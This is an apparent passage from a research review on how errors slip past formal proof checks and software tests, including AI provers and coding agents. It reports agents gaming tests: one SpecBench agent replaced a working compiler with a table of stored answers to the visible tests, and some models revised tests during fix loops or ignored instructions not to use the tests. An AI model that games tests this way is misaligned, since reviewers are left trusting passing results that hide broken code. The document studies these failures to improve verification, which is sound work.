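| Origin | Type | Corrected | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | Syntactic | 9 | A misplaced bracket put "= ∞" inside a limit instead of after it |
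| Translation | Semantic | 103 | A definition required every coefficient of a polynomial to be odd, including the zeros above its highest power |
| Translation | Misrepresentation | 140 | The translator left out a hypothesis that the source gives |
| Unstated detail | Implicit convention | 23 | The source asked only about sufficiently large numbers but didn't mention it |
| Source | Reporting | 15 | A later paper wrote "equal to" where an earlier one had "at most" |
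| Source | Mathematical | 1 | The source omitted a condition that made the problem hard |

About 87% of the errors arose in translation. Many came from conventions in Lean that differ from ordinary usage. For instance, no polynomial satisfied the definition in the second row because zero is an even number.

The remaining errors are harder to catch because the Lean statement can match the text perfectly. Problem 124 in a catalogue of questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős is a documented case. In November 2025, Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic, proved the catalogue's version of the problem in Lean. Nguyễn (2025) asked in *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, a thread on the Lean community's forum, whether this was a big deal. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard replied that an expert on the problem should first confirm the formal statement.

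Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* quotes the mathematician Terence Tao explaining that Erdős had left out a key hypothesis. Without it, the problem followed from a known result called Brown's criterion, but nobody had noticed until Aristotle found the proof. The proof was valid for the problem as written, but it did not solve the harder problem Erdős had intended.

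The table's only mathematical error, Erdős problem 728, shows how an omission can make a problem trivial. The problem asks for whole numbers a, b and n such that a!·b! divides n!·(a+b−n)!, where n! is the product of all the whole numbers from 1 to n. Both a and b must exceed a small fixed fraction of n, and a+b must exceed n by at least a fixed multiple of log n. The source gave no upper limit on a+b, so one can set a equal to n and make b as large as necessary, which makes both products n!·b!. The corrected version also requires a+b to stay below n plus a larger multiple of log n, which rules out this shortcut in general. Tao reports that AI later solved the version the community had reconstructed, more or less autonomously.

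Defects are also common in the benchmarks that researchers use to compare provers. In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) ran automatic checks on 13 versions of five Lean benchmarks, containing about 10,000 problems. The checks produced 4,833 warnings, of which 398 had a machine-checked certificate of a serious defect, such as contradictory hypotheses or a counterexample to the theorem. The counts include duplicates because several of the versions are copies of one another, and many of the warnings without certificates may be harmless.

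Lean's arithmetic accounts for many of the warnings. For natural numbers, Lean defines 2 − 3 as 0, and it defines division by zero as 0, so a formula copied from a textbook can change meaning without an error message. In one problem from CombiBench, a benchmark of combinatorics problems, a hypothesis required that no number smaller than N be a period of a sequence. But 0 counts as a period of every sequence, so nothing could satisfy the hypothesis and the theorem was vacuous. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found that such defects can raise a prover's score by making a problem trivial or lower it by making a problem impossible.

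### Statements that experts have reviewed

Reviewers can catch many of these errors before anyone relies on a proof. In the *Formal Conjectures* project, people who know both Lean and the relevant mathematics review every contribution. The collection also contains 2,144 small test statements, which check that new definitions behave correctly on simple cases. Automatic provers regularly try to prove and disprove the conjectures. Because an easy success is suspicious, a person inspects the result whenever a prover succeeds, and this usually exposes a faulty statement that had gone undetected.

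An audit of 100 statements from the project's first release still found at least 14 unfaithful ones. Seven differed slightly from the intended claim but were at least as hard as intended, and 4 were impossible to prove. The other 3 were weaker than the intended claim, and only these could lead someone to accept a proof of the wrong thing.

Human reviewers also disagree and make mistakes. In one of the audits by Zhang and colleagues, pairs of reviewers agreed on 76% to 91% of cases. The majority approved one statement that was false because it was missing the hypothesis a ≤ b. The error was found only when a model with access to Lean reviewed the statement.

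The strongest protection is a statement that other people wrote and checked before the solver started. In July 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a problem about polynomial maps that had been open since 1939. He had found it with a language model. According to Porto, others independently formalised the counterexample within hours in Lean and in Isabelle, a different proof assistant. The Lean proof used the statement of the conjecture already in *Formal Conjectures*. A proof that settled the Hopf problem, about whether the six-dimensional sphere has a complex structure, also used that problem's existing statement there.

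OpenAI did the same for its proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down when an outside force acts on the fluid. Its Lean version changed only details such as notation and imports in the project's statement. Anyone who doubts one of these results can read a short statement instead of a long proof.

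## Code fitted to the tests it can see

Most software has no formal statement to prove, so developers rely on tests. A model can read or run the visible tests while it works, but not the held-out ones. Test overfitting means that code passes the visible tests but fails held-out tests of the same requirement, whether through an oversight or a deliberate trick.

### Early program repair

Researchers ran into this problem before language models could write useful code. Around 2015, the leading tools for automatic program repair worked by trial and error. GenProg, one of the best known, deleted lines of a buggy program or copied in lines from elsewhere in it, then ran the tests, repeating this until a version passed them all or time ran out.

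In *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, Smith, Barr and colleagues collected 998 buggy programs that students had submitted in an introductory C course. Each assignment had two independent test suites. The instructor wrote one from the assignment's requirements, and the researchers generated the other to exercise every branch of a reference solution. The researchers used GenProg, an automated repair tool, to patch the programs using the instructor's tests, then ran the generated suite on the results. The median patch passed all of the instructor's tests but only 75% of the generated ones. When a program already passed most of its tests, the repair was at least as likely to break generated tests as to fix them.

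When the students fixed their own programs, they overfitted about as much as the tools did. They never saw the instructor's tests and learned only how many their code had passed, so overfitting doesn't require reading the tests.

The course assignments took only 13 to 24 lines to solve. *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (Qi, Long and colleagues, 2015) re-examined GenProg's results on 105 defects in much larger programs. GenProg's developers had reported repairing 55 of them. For 37 of the 55, no patch produced the right output even on the test inputs. These patches had passed because some of the test scripts checked only that the program exited without reporting an error. Of the other 18 defects, only 2 had a correct patch. Counted by defect, W was 96% with the original scripts and 89% with scripts that checked the output.

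GenProg produced 110 patches that passed a proper check of the output, and 104 of them were equivalent to a single deletion of functionality. Some patches removed features that users wanted, and others created security holes. Qi and colleagues then built Kali, a tool that can only remove functionality. Kali did at least as well as GenProg, finding passing patches for 27 of the 105 defects and correct patches for 3.

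They also added tests that exposed each wrong patch and ran GenProg again. It found no patches, probably because it could rarely construct a correct one. Another repair tool's possible edits included correct patches for 20 of the defects, but GenProg could make only 3 of those patches. *Test Case Generation for Program Repair* (2017) describes a similar result on 224 bugs in another collection, where extra generated tests changed the patches but rarely turned a wrong one into a correct one. Le, Thung and colleagues also found overfitting in tools that derive patches from logical constraints, so random editing wasn't the only cause.

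### Sampling until a test passes

A language model can write a correct fix far more often than GenProg could, but how much this helps depends on the task.

Suppose a model writes programs for one task, independently of one another, until one passes the tests. Each program is correct with probability p, and the tests accept every correct program. They also accept a wrong program with probability F, the false acceptance rate. One attempt can then end in three ways:

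- The program is right and accepted, with probability p.
- The program is wrong and accepted, with probability (1 − p)F.
- The program is wrong and rejected, with probability (1 − p)(1 − F), and the model tries again.

The model stops at the first acceptance, so the chance that the accepted program is wrong is the wrong share of the two accepting outcomes:

W = (1 − p)F / (p + (1 − p)F)

Suppose the tests catch 90% of wrong programs, so F is 0.1. If the model gets the task right half the time, W, the share of passing programs that are wrong, is 0.05 / 0.55, or 9%. If it gets a harder task right 5% of the time, W is 0.095 / 0.145, or 66%, so most of the programs that pass the same tests are wrong.

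The number of attempts doesn't appear in the formula, so for a single task, a program accepted on the tenth attempt is no more likely to be wrong than one accepted on the first. But across many tasks of different difficulty, W rises with the number of attempts, because the model soon finishes the easy tasks, leaving the hard ones. The table shows this for 50 tasks with p = 0.5 and 50 with p = 0.05, again with F = 0.1.

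| Attempts allowed per task | Accepted | Right | Wrong | W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34.8 | 27.5 | 7.3 | 21% |
| 3 | 64.2 | 47.8 | 16.4 | 26% |
| 10 | 89.5 | 59.1 | 30.5 | 34% |
| Unlimited | 100 | 62.7 | 37.3 | 37% |

Going from one attempt to three adds about 20 right programs and 9 wrong ones. Going from three to ten adds 11 right and 14 wrong, and all further attempts add 4 right and 7 wrong. A team should therefore have the least trust in the extra results it gets by sampling more. If a wrong program does as much harm as a right one does good, the best limit in this example is four attempts. If it does four times as much harm, even one attempt does more harm than good.

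A log of attempts would help a reviewer here. In the example, 21% of programs accepted on the first attempt are wrong, compared with 65% of those accepted on the tenth, because nearly every task that takes ten attempts is hard.

An unreliable test can also make retrying misleading, even when the code never changes. If the test passes a wrong program 10% of the time, that program has a 65% chance of passing at least once in ten independent runs. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that rerunning checks until they pass, without recording the attempts, selects for programs that passed by luck.

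### What resampling did on real benchmarks

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured the effect on the HumanEval and MBPP benchmarks, which each have an original set of tests and a much larger extended set. They accepted programs that passed the original tests, then used the extended tests to check which of those programs were correct. For HumanEval, each model wrote at least 200 programs per problem.

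Weaker models had a higher W. The accepted programs of several weak models were correct less often than a single unchecked program from GPT-4o, so those models could not have caught up by resampling against these tests, however many samples they drew. Most of the difference came from a minority of problems with poor tests.

One problem asks for the positive numbers in a list. A model's program converted the numbers to integers and passed the original tests, which contained only integers. It failed the extended tests because they included decimals, which the conversion changed. In a sample of ten such failures, Stroebl and colleagues also found programs that mishandled unusual inputs, such as an empty list, and programs that were too slow on large inputs.

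They then gave each correct program a value of 1, subtracted a penalty for each wrong one, and looked for the best limit on attempts. With a penalty of 4, the best limit was five or fewer for all four models they plotted, even though they did not count computing time. With a high enough penalty, the best choice was not to use the model at all.

W rose with the number of attempts because most problems were either very easy or very hard for a given model, as in the two-group example above. It rose steeply for Llama 3.1 70B but only gradually for the Code Llama models, and Stroebl and colleagues couldn't explain the difference. The study compared different numbers of attempts against the same tests, so it measured the effect of more resampling, not of showing a model the tests.

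Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, extends the calculation to tests that also reject some correct programs. If the tests accept a correct program with probability t, then one attempt ends in acceptance with probability s = tp + (1 − p)F. The chance of having submitted a right program after N attempts is:

(tp / s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

The second factor approaches 1 as N grows, so more attempts can't raise the product above the first factor. If the tests never accept a wrong program, false rejections only take time, since the model can keep trying. Otherwise they also lower the first factor, because after each one the model tries again and may submit a wrong program that passes. On the hard task above, tests that rejected half of the right programs would raise W from 66% to 79%.

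Iyengar also shows that repeated attempts help less when problems vary in difficulty. Llama 3 8B solved problems from a mathematics benchmark 27% of the time on average. If the problems had all been equally hard, ten attempts would have produced at least one right answer for 96% of them. The actual figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems. Switching to a second model would be of limited help, because the one Iyengar tried struggled with largely the same problems.

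Iyengar found that F rises as models get better, on extended versions of HumanEval and MBPP and on a set of competition problems. A stronger model's wrong programs are probably closer to being right, so a test is more likely to miss the error. This is compatible with the result from Stroebl and colleagues, which concerns W. A stronger model also writes fewer wrong programs, so W can fall even while F rises. A team that switches to a better model can't assume that its tests will catch the same share of mistakes.

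W can be very low when tests are thorough. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) reports a check of bug fixes for problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of contest problems with tests designed to catch wrong solutions. Experts examined 216 fixes that passed the tests but differed from the reference fix, and rejected 4 of them (1.9%). Fixing a bug in a nearly correct program may be easier than writing a program from scratch. For whole programs on LiveCodeBench, the same paper cites a W of 6.5% in a sample of 101. Neither figure compares work done with and without the tests.

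### Revising code against generated tests

Unlike contest problems, bug reports usually don't come with tests, so some coding systems ask a model to write a test from the report and then use it to judge the model's own fix. *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues, 2026) measured what happens when the model can also revise its fix until the test passes. It is the closest published study of whether access to tests raises undetected errors in real projects.

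The researchers used 449 tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark built from bug reports and feature requests in open-source Python projects. For each task, one system wrote a fix and another wrote a test, both using the same model. If the fix failed the test, the model received the test, its results and some extra debugging information, and had up to 15 rounds to revise. The researchers then ran the project's own tests, which the model had not seen. In the table, a right fix is one that passed these tests.

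| Model | Arrangement | Accepted | Right | Wrong | W | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | First draft only | 229 | 179 | 50 | 21.8% | 11.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | With revision | 251 | 187 | 64 | 25.5% | 14.3% |
| GPT-4o | First draft only | 176 | 118 | 58 | 33.0% | 12.9% |
| GPT-4o | With revision | 198 | 127 | 71 | 35.9% | 15.8% |

The loop left every accepted first draft unchanged, so its effect shows in the newly accepted fixes. For Claude, 14 of these 22 fixes (64%) were wrong, compared with 22% of the fixes accepted at first. For GPT-4o, 13 of 22 were wrong.

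Claude had 8 newly accepted correct fixes but solved only 5 more tasks overall, while its undetected errors rose by 14. One of the 8 tasks already had a correct first draft that the generated test had wrongly rejected, and on two other tasks Claude revised a correct first draft into an incorrect one.

One of the tasks came from Django, a framework for building websites. Its administration pages showed stored JSON data in Python's notation, with single quotation marks instead of double ones. The generated test checked one value, `{"foo": "bar"}`. Claude's first fix failed this test, so Claude revised it to convert the value with Python's standard JSON function and to show an empty placeholder if the conversion failed. The new version passed. But the project's tests also included a value that JSON can't represent, and they required the page to show it in Python notation. The revised code showed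 the placeholder instead, so a user would have seen no data. This error came from a gap in both the generated test and the bug report, since neither included such a value.

Ahmed and colleagues tried to reduce overfitting by hiding information during revision. Each cell shows how many newly accepted fixes were right, then how many were wrong.

| What the model received | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
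|---|---|---|
| The test and extra debugging information | 8 / 14 | 9 / 13 |
| Extra debugging information, but not the test | 5 / 13 | 5 / 12 |
| Only whether the test passed | 6 / 8 | 5 / 11 |

When the models were told only whether their code passed, they produced fewer newly accepted fixes, both right and wrong, and most were still wrong. Copying expected answers from the test therefore can't be the whole explanation. A model that knows only that it failed is doing something close to resampling, and the tasks left after the first round are mostly hard. But each condition had only 14 to 22 newly accepted fixes, so the differences between the rows could easily be chance.

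The loop also let the model revise the test, either alone or along with the code. This happened in 4 of Claude's 22 newly accepted cases and 6 of GPT-4o's. Revising the test wasn't cheating, because the generated test might have been wrong, but it means acceptance didn't always reflect better code.

In a final experiment, the models revised their code against the project's real tests for the new behaviour. W fell to 5.8% for Claude (13 of 223) and 11.3% for GPT-4o (22 of 194). The decline overstates the improvement, because these tests were no longer an independent check. Only older tests of existing features were still held out, so these counts include only wrong fixes that broke an existing feature. Ahmed and colleagues report that Claude solved 14 more tasks than before, or about 3% of the total, although another count in the paper doesn't match this figure.

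The experiment has no condition in which the model gets 15 more rounds without a test, so it doesn't separate the effect of the test from that of extra attempts. Validators also affected the first drafts, because the system that wrote them used tests to choose among candidates. Both models are now old. A current model would solve more of these tasks on the first attempt, which should lower W, but nobody has repeated the experiment with one to see how its revisions turn out.

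### Larger programs

The fixes in SWE-bench change a small part of an existing program. Agents now also write whole systems, which contain far more code than anyone is likely to read, so the tests may be the only check. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 30 such tasks, ranging from a program that reads JSON to an operating system kernel. The reference solutions run from 1,500 to 110,000 lines.

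Zhao and colleagues gave each agent a written specification and a set of visible tests, most of which checked one feature each. For a database, separate visible tests covered joining two tables, grouping rows and filtering groups. The held-out tests combined the features, for example in one query that joined, grouped and filtered. They define the reward hacking gap as the share of visible tests passed minus the share of held-out tests passed. The agents tested were Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6, and the open-source agent OpenCode with several other models.

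Nearly all the agents passed almost all the visible tests, but their held-out results varied widely. Claude Code's gap between visible and held-out scores was 43 to 48 percentage points, depending on how the surrounding software chose which version of the program to develop further. Weaker models had larger gaps than stronger ones.

Gaps also grew with program size. The largest gap was 21 points for tasks whose reference solution was under 10,000 lines, and 100 points for those over 25,000 lines, where a program passed every visible test and no held-out test. The 90th percentile gap, which only a tenth of runs exceeded, rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in size. But size explained only about a fifth of the variation, and some large tasks split into independent parts.

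More search didn't reliably close the gap. In each run, the agent produced a series of versions, and the software used visible test results to choose which ones to keep or extend. The typical gap never fell to zero, and it grew in later steps for some agents. The worst gaps often grew too.

This selection went wrong in one run on the C compiler task. The agent wrote a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. A later version, a table of stored answers to the visible tests, passed 97% of them and none of the held-out tests. The search software chose the later version because its visible score was higher. This was deliberate evasion, but it was also a form of the resampling problem, since a longer search has more chances to find a program that scores higher than it should.

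An earlier study by the same team, included in the appendix, found a similar pattern when agents optimised GPU kernels for speed. The agents could see how fast each kernel ran on its own, and the researchers then measured whether it made the training of a full model faster. The gap between the share of tasks that improved on the visible measurement and the share that made training faster grew from 26 percentage points after 10 steps to 58 after 100.

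### Is the gap reward hacking?

Reward hacking usually means raising a measured score in a way that defeats the score's purpose. Zhao and colleagues argue that any positive gap counts as reward hacking. They reason that the specification already requires the features to work together, so a program that meets it would pass both sets of tests.

But the gap also includes failures that don't come from fitting code to the tests, because a test that combines several features is harder to pass than a test of one. Suppose an agent never looks at the tests, and each feature it writes works 95% of the time, independently of the others. Its program would pass about 95% of the single-feature tests, 86% of the tests that combine three features and 77% of those that combine five. The gap would then be 9 to 18 points.

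The case studies in *SpecBench* support this objection. In a typical database, the agent wrote separate code for joining, grouping and filtering, and each part worked alone. When a query joined two tables and then grouped the result by a column from the second table, the grouping code couldn't find that column. The program passed every visible test and 35% of the held-out ones. Zhao and colleagues call this failure feature isolation and say that it isn't deliberate, and that deliberate exploits were rare.

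*SpecBench* also tested a C compiler of 186,000 lines that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under human supervision. The compiler's developers had relied on a different suite of over 900 C programs, which it passed in full. It passed 97.8% of the visible tests in *SpecBench* and 83.3% of the held-out ones. This gap of 14.5 points can't come from overfitting to the visible tests, because the developers didn't use them. Nearly all the compiler's failures came from accepting invalid programs, such as one that passes three arguments to a function that takes two. This is a real flaw, which the developers' suite couldn't reveal because it contained only valid programs, but it isn't reward hacking in the usual sense.

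A gap of zero doesn't necessarily mean a compiler works, either. Some compilers in the experiment had no gap because they didn't work at all and failed both sets of tests. The gap also can't be converted into U or W, because it compares shares of tests, while those rates count whole programs. If a team released only programs that passed every visible test, a program would count as one undetected error whether it failed one held-out test or all of them.

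*SpecBench* can't show that visible tests cause the gap, because it has no condition in which agents work from the specification alone. In the closest experiment, Zhao and colleagues added visible tests that combined features. The gap fell from 35 to 9 points on the database task, rose by 25 points on the C compiler, and barely changed on several other tasks. Extra tests may help an agent that could do the work but didn't know what to aim for, and they also leave fewer requirements unchecked. Held-out scores would be a better guide here than the gap, because the gap also shrinks when an agent fails more visible tests.

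The results are still a good reason not to release a large program just because it passes tests of its separate features. They don't show how often agents fit their code to the tests, or whether the programs would have been better or worse if the agents had seen no tests.

### Tests placed in the prompt

*Artificial or Just Artful?* (Ben Sghaier, Delcourt and Sahraoui, 2025) compares short programs that models wrote with and without visible tests. Five models attempted 148 difficult Python tasks, seeing the task description alone, with about half of the tests, or with all of them. Some prompts that included tests also told the model not to use them when writing the code. The table gives the share of tasks on which a single program passed the complete test suite.

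| Model | No tests | Half the tests | All tests | All tests, told not to use them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 23.6% | 42.6% | 54.7% | 56.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 24.3% | 41.2% | 50.7% | 50.0% |
| GPT-5 nano | 24.4% | 39.5% | 49.2% | 52.4% |
| OpenCoder 8B | 17.6% | 29.7% | 37.8% | 38.5% |
| Ministral 8B | 15.5% | 29.1% | 37.2% | 37.8% |

Seeing every test roughly doubled the success rate, but the researchers graded the programs with the same tests, so the increase could reflect better programs or overfitted ones. The column for half the tests is more informative because a program also had to pass the hidden half to count as a success, and the success rate still rose by 12 to 19 points. The visible tests must therefore have contained information that also helped the models pass the hidden ones. This is plausible because the task descriptions were vague, and the tests filled in details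 such as the exact wording of an error message.

Telling the models not to use the tests made almost no difference to their success. Ben Sghaier and colleagues conclude that the models override explicit prohibitions. That may be too strong, since the prompt still contained the tests and a model can't easily write as if it had never read them. The instruction did affect Phi-4 and Ministral, whose programs stayed much closer to the versions they had written without tests.

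Models sometimes passed more tests while doing less of the task. One description asked for a program that reads data from "a given URL or local file". Without tests, the models assumed that a local file would have an ordinary path, such as `/home/user/data`. The tests used the form `file://`, and models that had seen them wrote code that handled only this form. Those programs passed, which the study's measure counts as an improvement, but a user who typed an ordinary path would get an error.

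In another case, adding tests to the prompt made the code worse. The task was to process a list of countries and raise an error if the list was missing. With half the tests in the prompt, OpenCoder wrote code that passed the whole suite. When the prompt included all the tests, one of which used an empty list, the new program replaced a missing list with an empty one, so it never raised the error and failed the suite. Across the study, showing a model all the tests made 213 to 230 of the 854 individual tests newly pass and 32 to 49 newly fail.

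These are small models, but visible tests also help much stronger ones. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) reports an experiment in which agents handled a series of requests on the same code. The code came with the tests from earlier requests in one condition but not the other, and the tests for the newly requested behaviour were hidden in both. Seeing the earlier tests raised the success of GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 by 4 to 5 points, whether an agent or a person had written the existing code. The tests showed when a change broke an old feature, and they revealed names and conventions needed for the next request.

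Some of this gain may also come from grading, because the visible tests were among those used to judge the agent's success. Neither experiment reports how many programs passed the visible tests but failed the hidden ones. The results therefore show that visible tests lead to more working code, but not whether they also lead to more undetected errors.

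## What makes a test gate catch wrong code

A test gate is a set of tests that a team relies on to decide whether to merge code. How much wrong code gets through depends on the inputs the tests use, the properties they check in each result, and the source of the expected answers.

### How each part limits a gate

Chen and colleagues, who studied how models repair programs after software updates, mention a program that adds up payments with Python's `sum` function, which Python 3.12 made less prone to rounding errors. Ten payments of 0.1 add up to 0.9999999999999999 in Python 3.9, but to exactly 1.0 in Python 3.12. The new total is more accurate, but it no longer matches the one the business stored before the update, and the program runs without crashing or showing an error.

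A correct repair has to reproduce the stored totals. Adding the payments one by one in a plain loop does this, because it repeats the old rounding. Python's `math.fsum` returns 1.0, which is wrong here, and the unchanged original program is also wrong.

A test with payments of 0.5 and 0.25 can't distinguish these programs. Computers store both numbers exactly, so every program returns 0.75. Ten payments of 0.1 expose the difference, but only if the test compares totals exactly. If it checks only that the result is a number, or is within a cent of 1, all the programs pass.

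A test also needs the right expected answer. Someone who works out the total by hand will write 1.0, and the test will accept the wrong programs and reject the right one. Running the old program on the old version of Python gives the value the business stored. This method needs an old program that worked, so it suits software updates better than new features.

In an exploratory study of 33 tasks, Chen and colleagues kept the inputs fixed and changed what the gate checked. A gate that checked only whether the program ran and printed output of the right shape let through 80% of wrong repairs. Checking every stated requirement cut this to 36%, and so did comparing the output with the old program's. But if a repair counts as right whenever it meets the stated requirements, the comparison also rejected 26% of right repairs, because they didn't match details of the old output that the requirements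 didn't cover.

### One input from the release note

The main study tested whether better inputs could catch the rest. Chen and colleagues set their hypotheses in advance and built 73 tasks around Python, Node.js (which runs JavaScript outside a browser) and the database SQLite. Sixty-six tasks involved a documented change in the software, and seven were controls with no change. Each repair was a choice from a menu of code fragments, so the researchers could run every possible repair and judge it on hidden inputs. The `sum` task had six possible programs, one of them correct.

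The basic gate ran typical inputs and checked every requirement. The researchers then added one edge input per task, written from the release note for the change. On the 52 affected tasks reserved for the final test, this cut F, the share of wrong repairs that the gate released, from 41.0% to 6.5%, while false rejection stayed at 1.0%. The edge input helped most where the software change raised no error, as with `sum`. F fell from 57.1% to 8.0% on those tasks, and from 29.7% to 5.3% on tasks where the old program failed with an error.

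In 18 of the 52 tasks, the old program passed the basic gate without any repair. A team can easily check for this by running its unrepaired program through the gate. If the program passes, the gate isn't testing the change.

Chen and colleagues accepted an edge input only if it made the old program fail, so this rule guaranteed part of the improvement. But the edge inputs also caught most of the other wrong repairs, which the rule didn't require. The result held for 15 changes that the researchers added after first seeing the effect, where F fell from 47.1% to 6.1%.

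The 41% figure depends on the menu as well as the gate. Expanding the menu from 405 fragments to 1,491 lowered F for the basic gate to 27.8%, because most of the new wrong repairs failed on typical inputs. But the number of wrong repairs that passed the basic gate rose from 113 to 445, and with the edge input it rose from 14 to 46.

### Inputs written by models

If nobody on the team can write edge inputs, a model may be able to. Chen and colleagues gave GPT-5.6-luna, a low-cost OpenAI model, the release note, the requirements and a typical input, but not the program, the menu or the hidden inputs. The expected answers again came from the old program. Adding one input from the model cut F from 41.0% to 13.0%, and adding up to three cut it to 7.0%. Three of the model's inputs happened to match hidden ones, and without them F was 9.0%.

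The researchers also asked the model to mark any input for which the old answer should no longer apply, then tested a gate that left those inputs out. F rose to 15.7%, and false rejection didn't improve. The model had tended to mark the inputs that exposed the change, the ones the gate needed most.

Weaker models wrote less useful inputs. In a later round with a larger menu, F was 5.8% with GPT-5.6-luna's inputs and 18.2% with Qwen3-8B's. Inputs from a larger model, qwen3.6-35b-a3b, gave 9.4% but raised false rejection from 1.0% to 8.3%. For a program with a deadline of 0.05 seconds, its inputs used delays of 0.049 and 0.051 seconds, so the result varied from run to run.

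Chen and colleagues then had four models choose repairs from the original menu. Each model saw the gate's inputs before choosing. If the gate rejected its choice, the model learned only that it had failed and could revise once. The table shows how many wrong repairs each arrangement let through in 456 attempts per model.

| Model | No gate | Typical inputs | Typical inputs and the model's own | Typical inputs and the edge input |
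|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | 45 | 22 | 9 | 7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 182 | 98 | 80 | 24 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 111 | 71 | 47 | 8 |
| qwen3.6-35b-a3b | 97 | 49 | 30 | 7 |

The first two columns start from the same first choices, so comparing them shows that even a weak gate with one revision released far fewer wrong repairs than no gate. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the rejections from that of the revisions.

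Adding the edge input didn't reduce the number of right repairs for any model. For gpt-oss-20b, right repairs rose from 320 to 353, perhaps because the input gave the model useful information about the change.

The models' own inputs helped less, and none of those reductions was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Weak models often failed to write any valid inputs. Qwen3-8B wrote valid inputs for only 30 of the 73 tasks, compared with 71 for GPT-5.6-luna.

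Chen and colleagues found no sign that a model's own tests miss more of its mistakes than another model's tests do, as they might if the tests shared its misunderstandings. On the 21 tasks for which every model had written inputs, gates built from a model's own inputs released 16.1% of its wrong first choices on average, and gates built from other models' inputs released 18.7%. The strongest model's inputs worked best or tied for best on every model's repairs. This is only weak evidence for choosing a strong test writer over an independent one, because the researchers made the comparison after seeing the main results and it covers few wrong repairs.

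### Harder mistakes and whole programs

Many wrong repairs in the first menu were easy to reject, so Chen and colleagues added 233 fragments that gave the same output as the old program on typical inputs. As intended, the basic gate released 99.0% of the wrong programs built from these fragments. With the edge input, the gate still released 16.8% on average across tasks.

Of these 297 harder wrong programs, 31 passed the edge input. Some contained a limit or constant that was slightly off, and others handled the one value in the edge input but not its neighbours. GPT-5.6-luna's inputs let 24 through, but only 10 passed both sets. Several inputs around the point where behaviour changes are therefore safer than one. The models rarely chose these fragments, and with the edge input in the gate, they released only three such mistakes across all attempts.

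A menu also leaves out mistakes that nobody thought to include, so Chen and colleagues asked three of the models to write whole programs. Each model made 208 attempts. The table includes only programs that ran without errors on the typical input. Each of the last three columns gives two figures, first without the edge input and then with it.

| Model | Right programs | Wrong programs | Wrong programs released | F (%) | W (%) |
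|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 94 | 43 | 25 → 6 | 51.7 → 11.4 | 21.0 → 6.0 |
| qwen3.6-35b-a3b | 109 | 65 | 47 → 9 | 65.3 → 11.3 | 30.1 → 7.6 |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 176 | 23 | 17 → 12 | 71.3 → 48.1 | 8.8 → 6.4 |

F is an average over software changes, so it differs slightly from the ratio of the counts. W, the share of accepted programs that are wrong, is calculated from the counts.

GPT-5.6-luna wrote the fewest wrong programs, but the edge input caught few of them. This fits Iyengar's finding that a stronger model's wrong programs are more likely to pass a given test. With the edge input in the gate, W was 6% to 8% for all three models, so an accepted program from GPT-5.6-luna was about as likely to be wrong as one from a weaker model, though GPT-5.6-luna still produced far more right programs. The 48.1% is a rough estimate because GPT-5.6-luna's 23 wrong programs covered only nine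 software changes.

The models also wrote their own test cases for these programs, but many of the expected answers were wrong. As a result, gpt-oss-20b's tests would have rejected 61 of its 94 correct programs, and GPT-5.6-luna's would have rejected 23 of its 176. The old program avoided this problem by supplying the correct answers.

The researchers wrote the tasks, the edge inputs and the hidden inputs from the same release notes, which probably makes their edge inputs look better than another team's would. GPT-5.6-luna's similar results reduce this worry but don't remove it, because the researchers still wrote the hidden inputs. A model audited the 73 tasks and flagged some part of 34, most often because a check seemed stricter than the requirement. Three people reviewed 40 of the tasks for excessive strictness and upheld none of the 11 strictness flags among them, but one of the reviewers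 was the paper's first author.

The tester can also use a release note to decide where to look. Most programming tasks don't come with one, so a single edge input is unlikely to achieve as much on them.

### Security holes behind passing tests

Functional tests check that a program does what its users want, but they often don't check that it resists attacks. In *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026) looked for repairs that passed their tests but were still insecure. They ran seven agent systems, all built on GPT-4o-mini, on 150 Python security tasks.

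In one task, a program built a command from outside input and passed it to the operating system's shell. An attacker could add a second command to the input, and the shell would run both. The agent's repair renamed some variables and limited the input's length but kept the shell call. It passed because the tests used only harmless inputs, but a short malicious command would still have worked.

The agents produced 1,030 valid results. Bai and colleagues used a security scanner and a risk score to flag 252 that had passed the functional checks, then reviewed them by hand and confirmed 170 as insecure. U is therefore at least 16.5%, and could be higher because nobody reviewed the unflagged results. Bai and colleagues also chose tasks partly to find more examples of certain failures, so the rate doesn't estimate how often agents write insecure repairs in general.

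In 82 of the 170 cases, the agent left out a necessary protection, often by keeping a dangerous function that was already in the code. In 36, it added a protection that an attacker could bypass. The other 52 contained a new weakness, such as a password or signing key written directly into the program. Some systems had a separate reviewer agent, but it rarely noticed the problem. In one case, the reviewer approved code that could let users read files outside the intended folder, because it had checked only whether the requested features were present.

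Bai and colleagues argue that better test coverage alone is unlikely to eliminate these failures. That is true of a key written into the source code, since the program can behave correctly on every input. But a test could catch the shell example by supplying a malicious input and checking that the second command doesn't run. That gate lacked an input and an assertion, like the weak gates in the study of software updates. For weaknesses that don't affect behaviour, a team needs a scanner or a human reviewer.

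All the agents used the same model, which is old and fairly weak, and the study didn't compare repairs written with and without access to the tests. Newer models may leave fewer weaknesses of this kind, but tests that use only harmless inputs will still miss them.

### What maintainers refuse to merge

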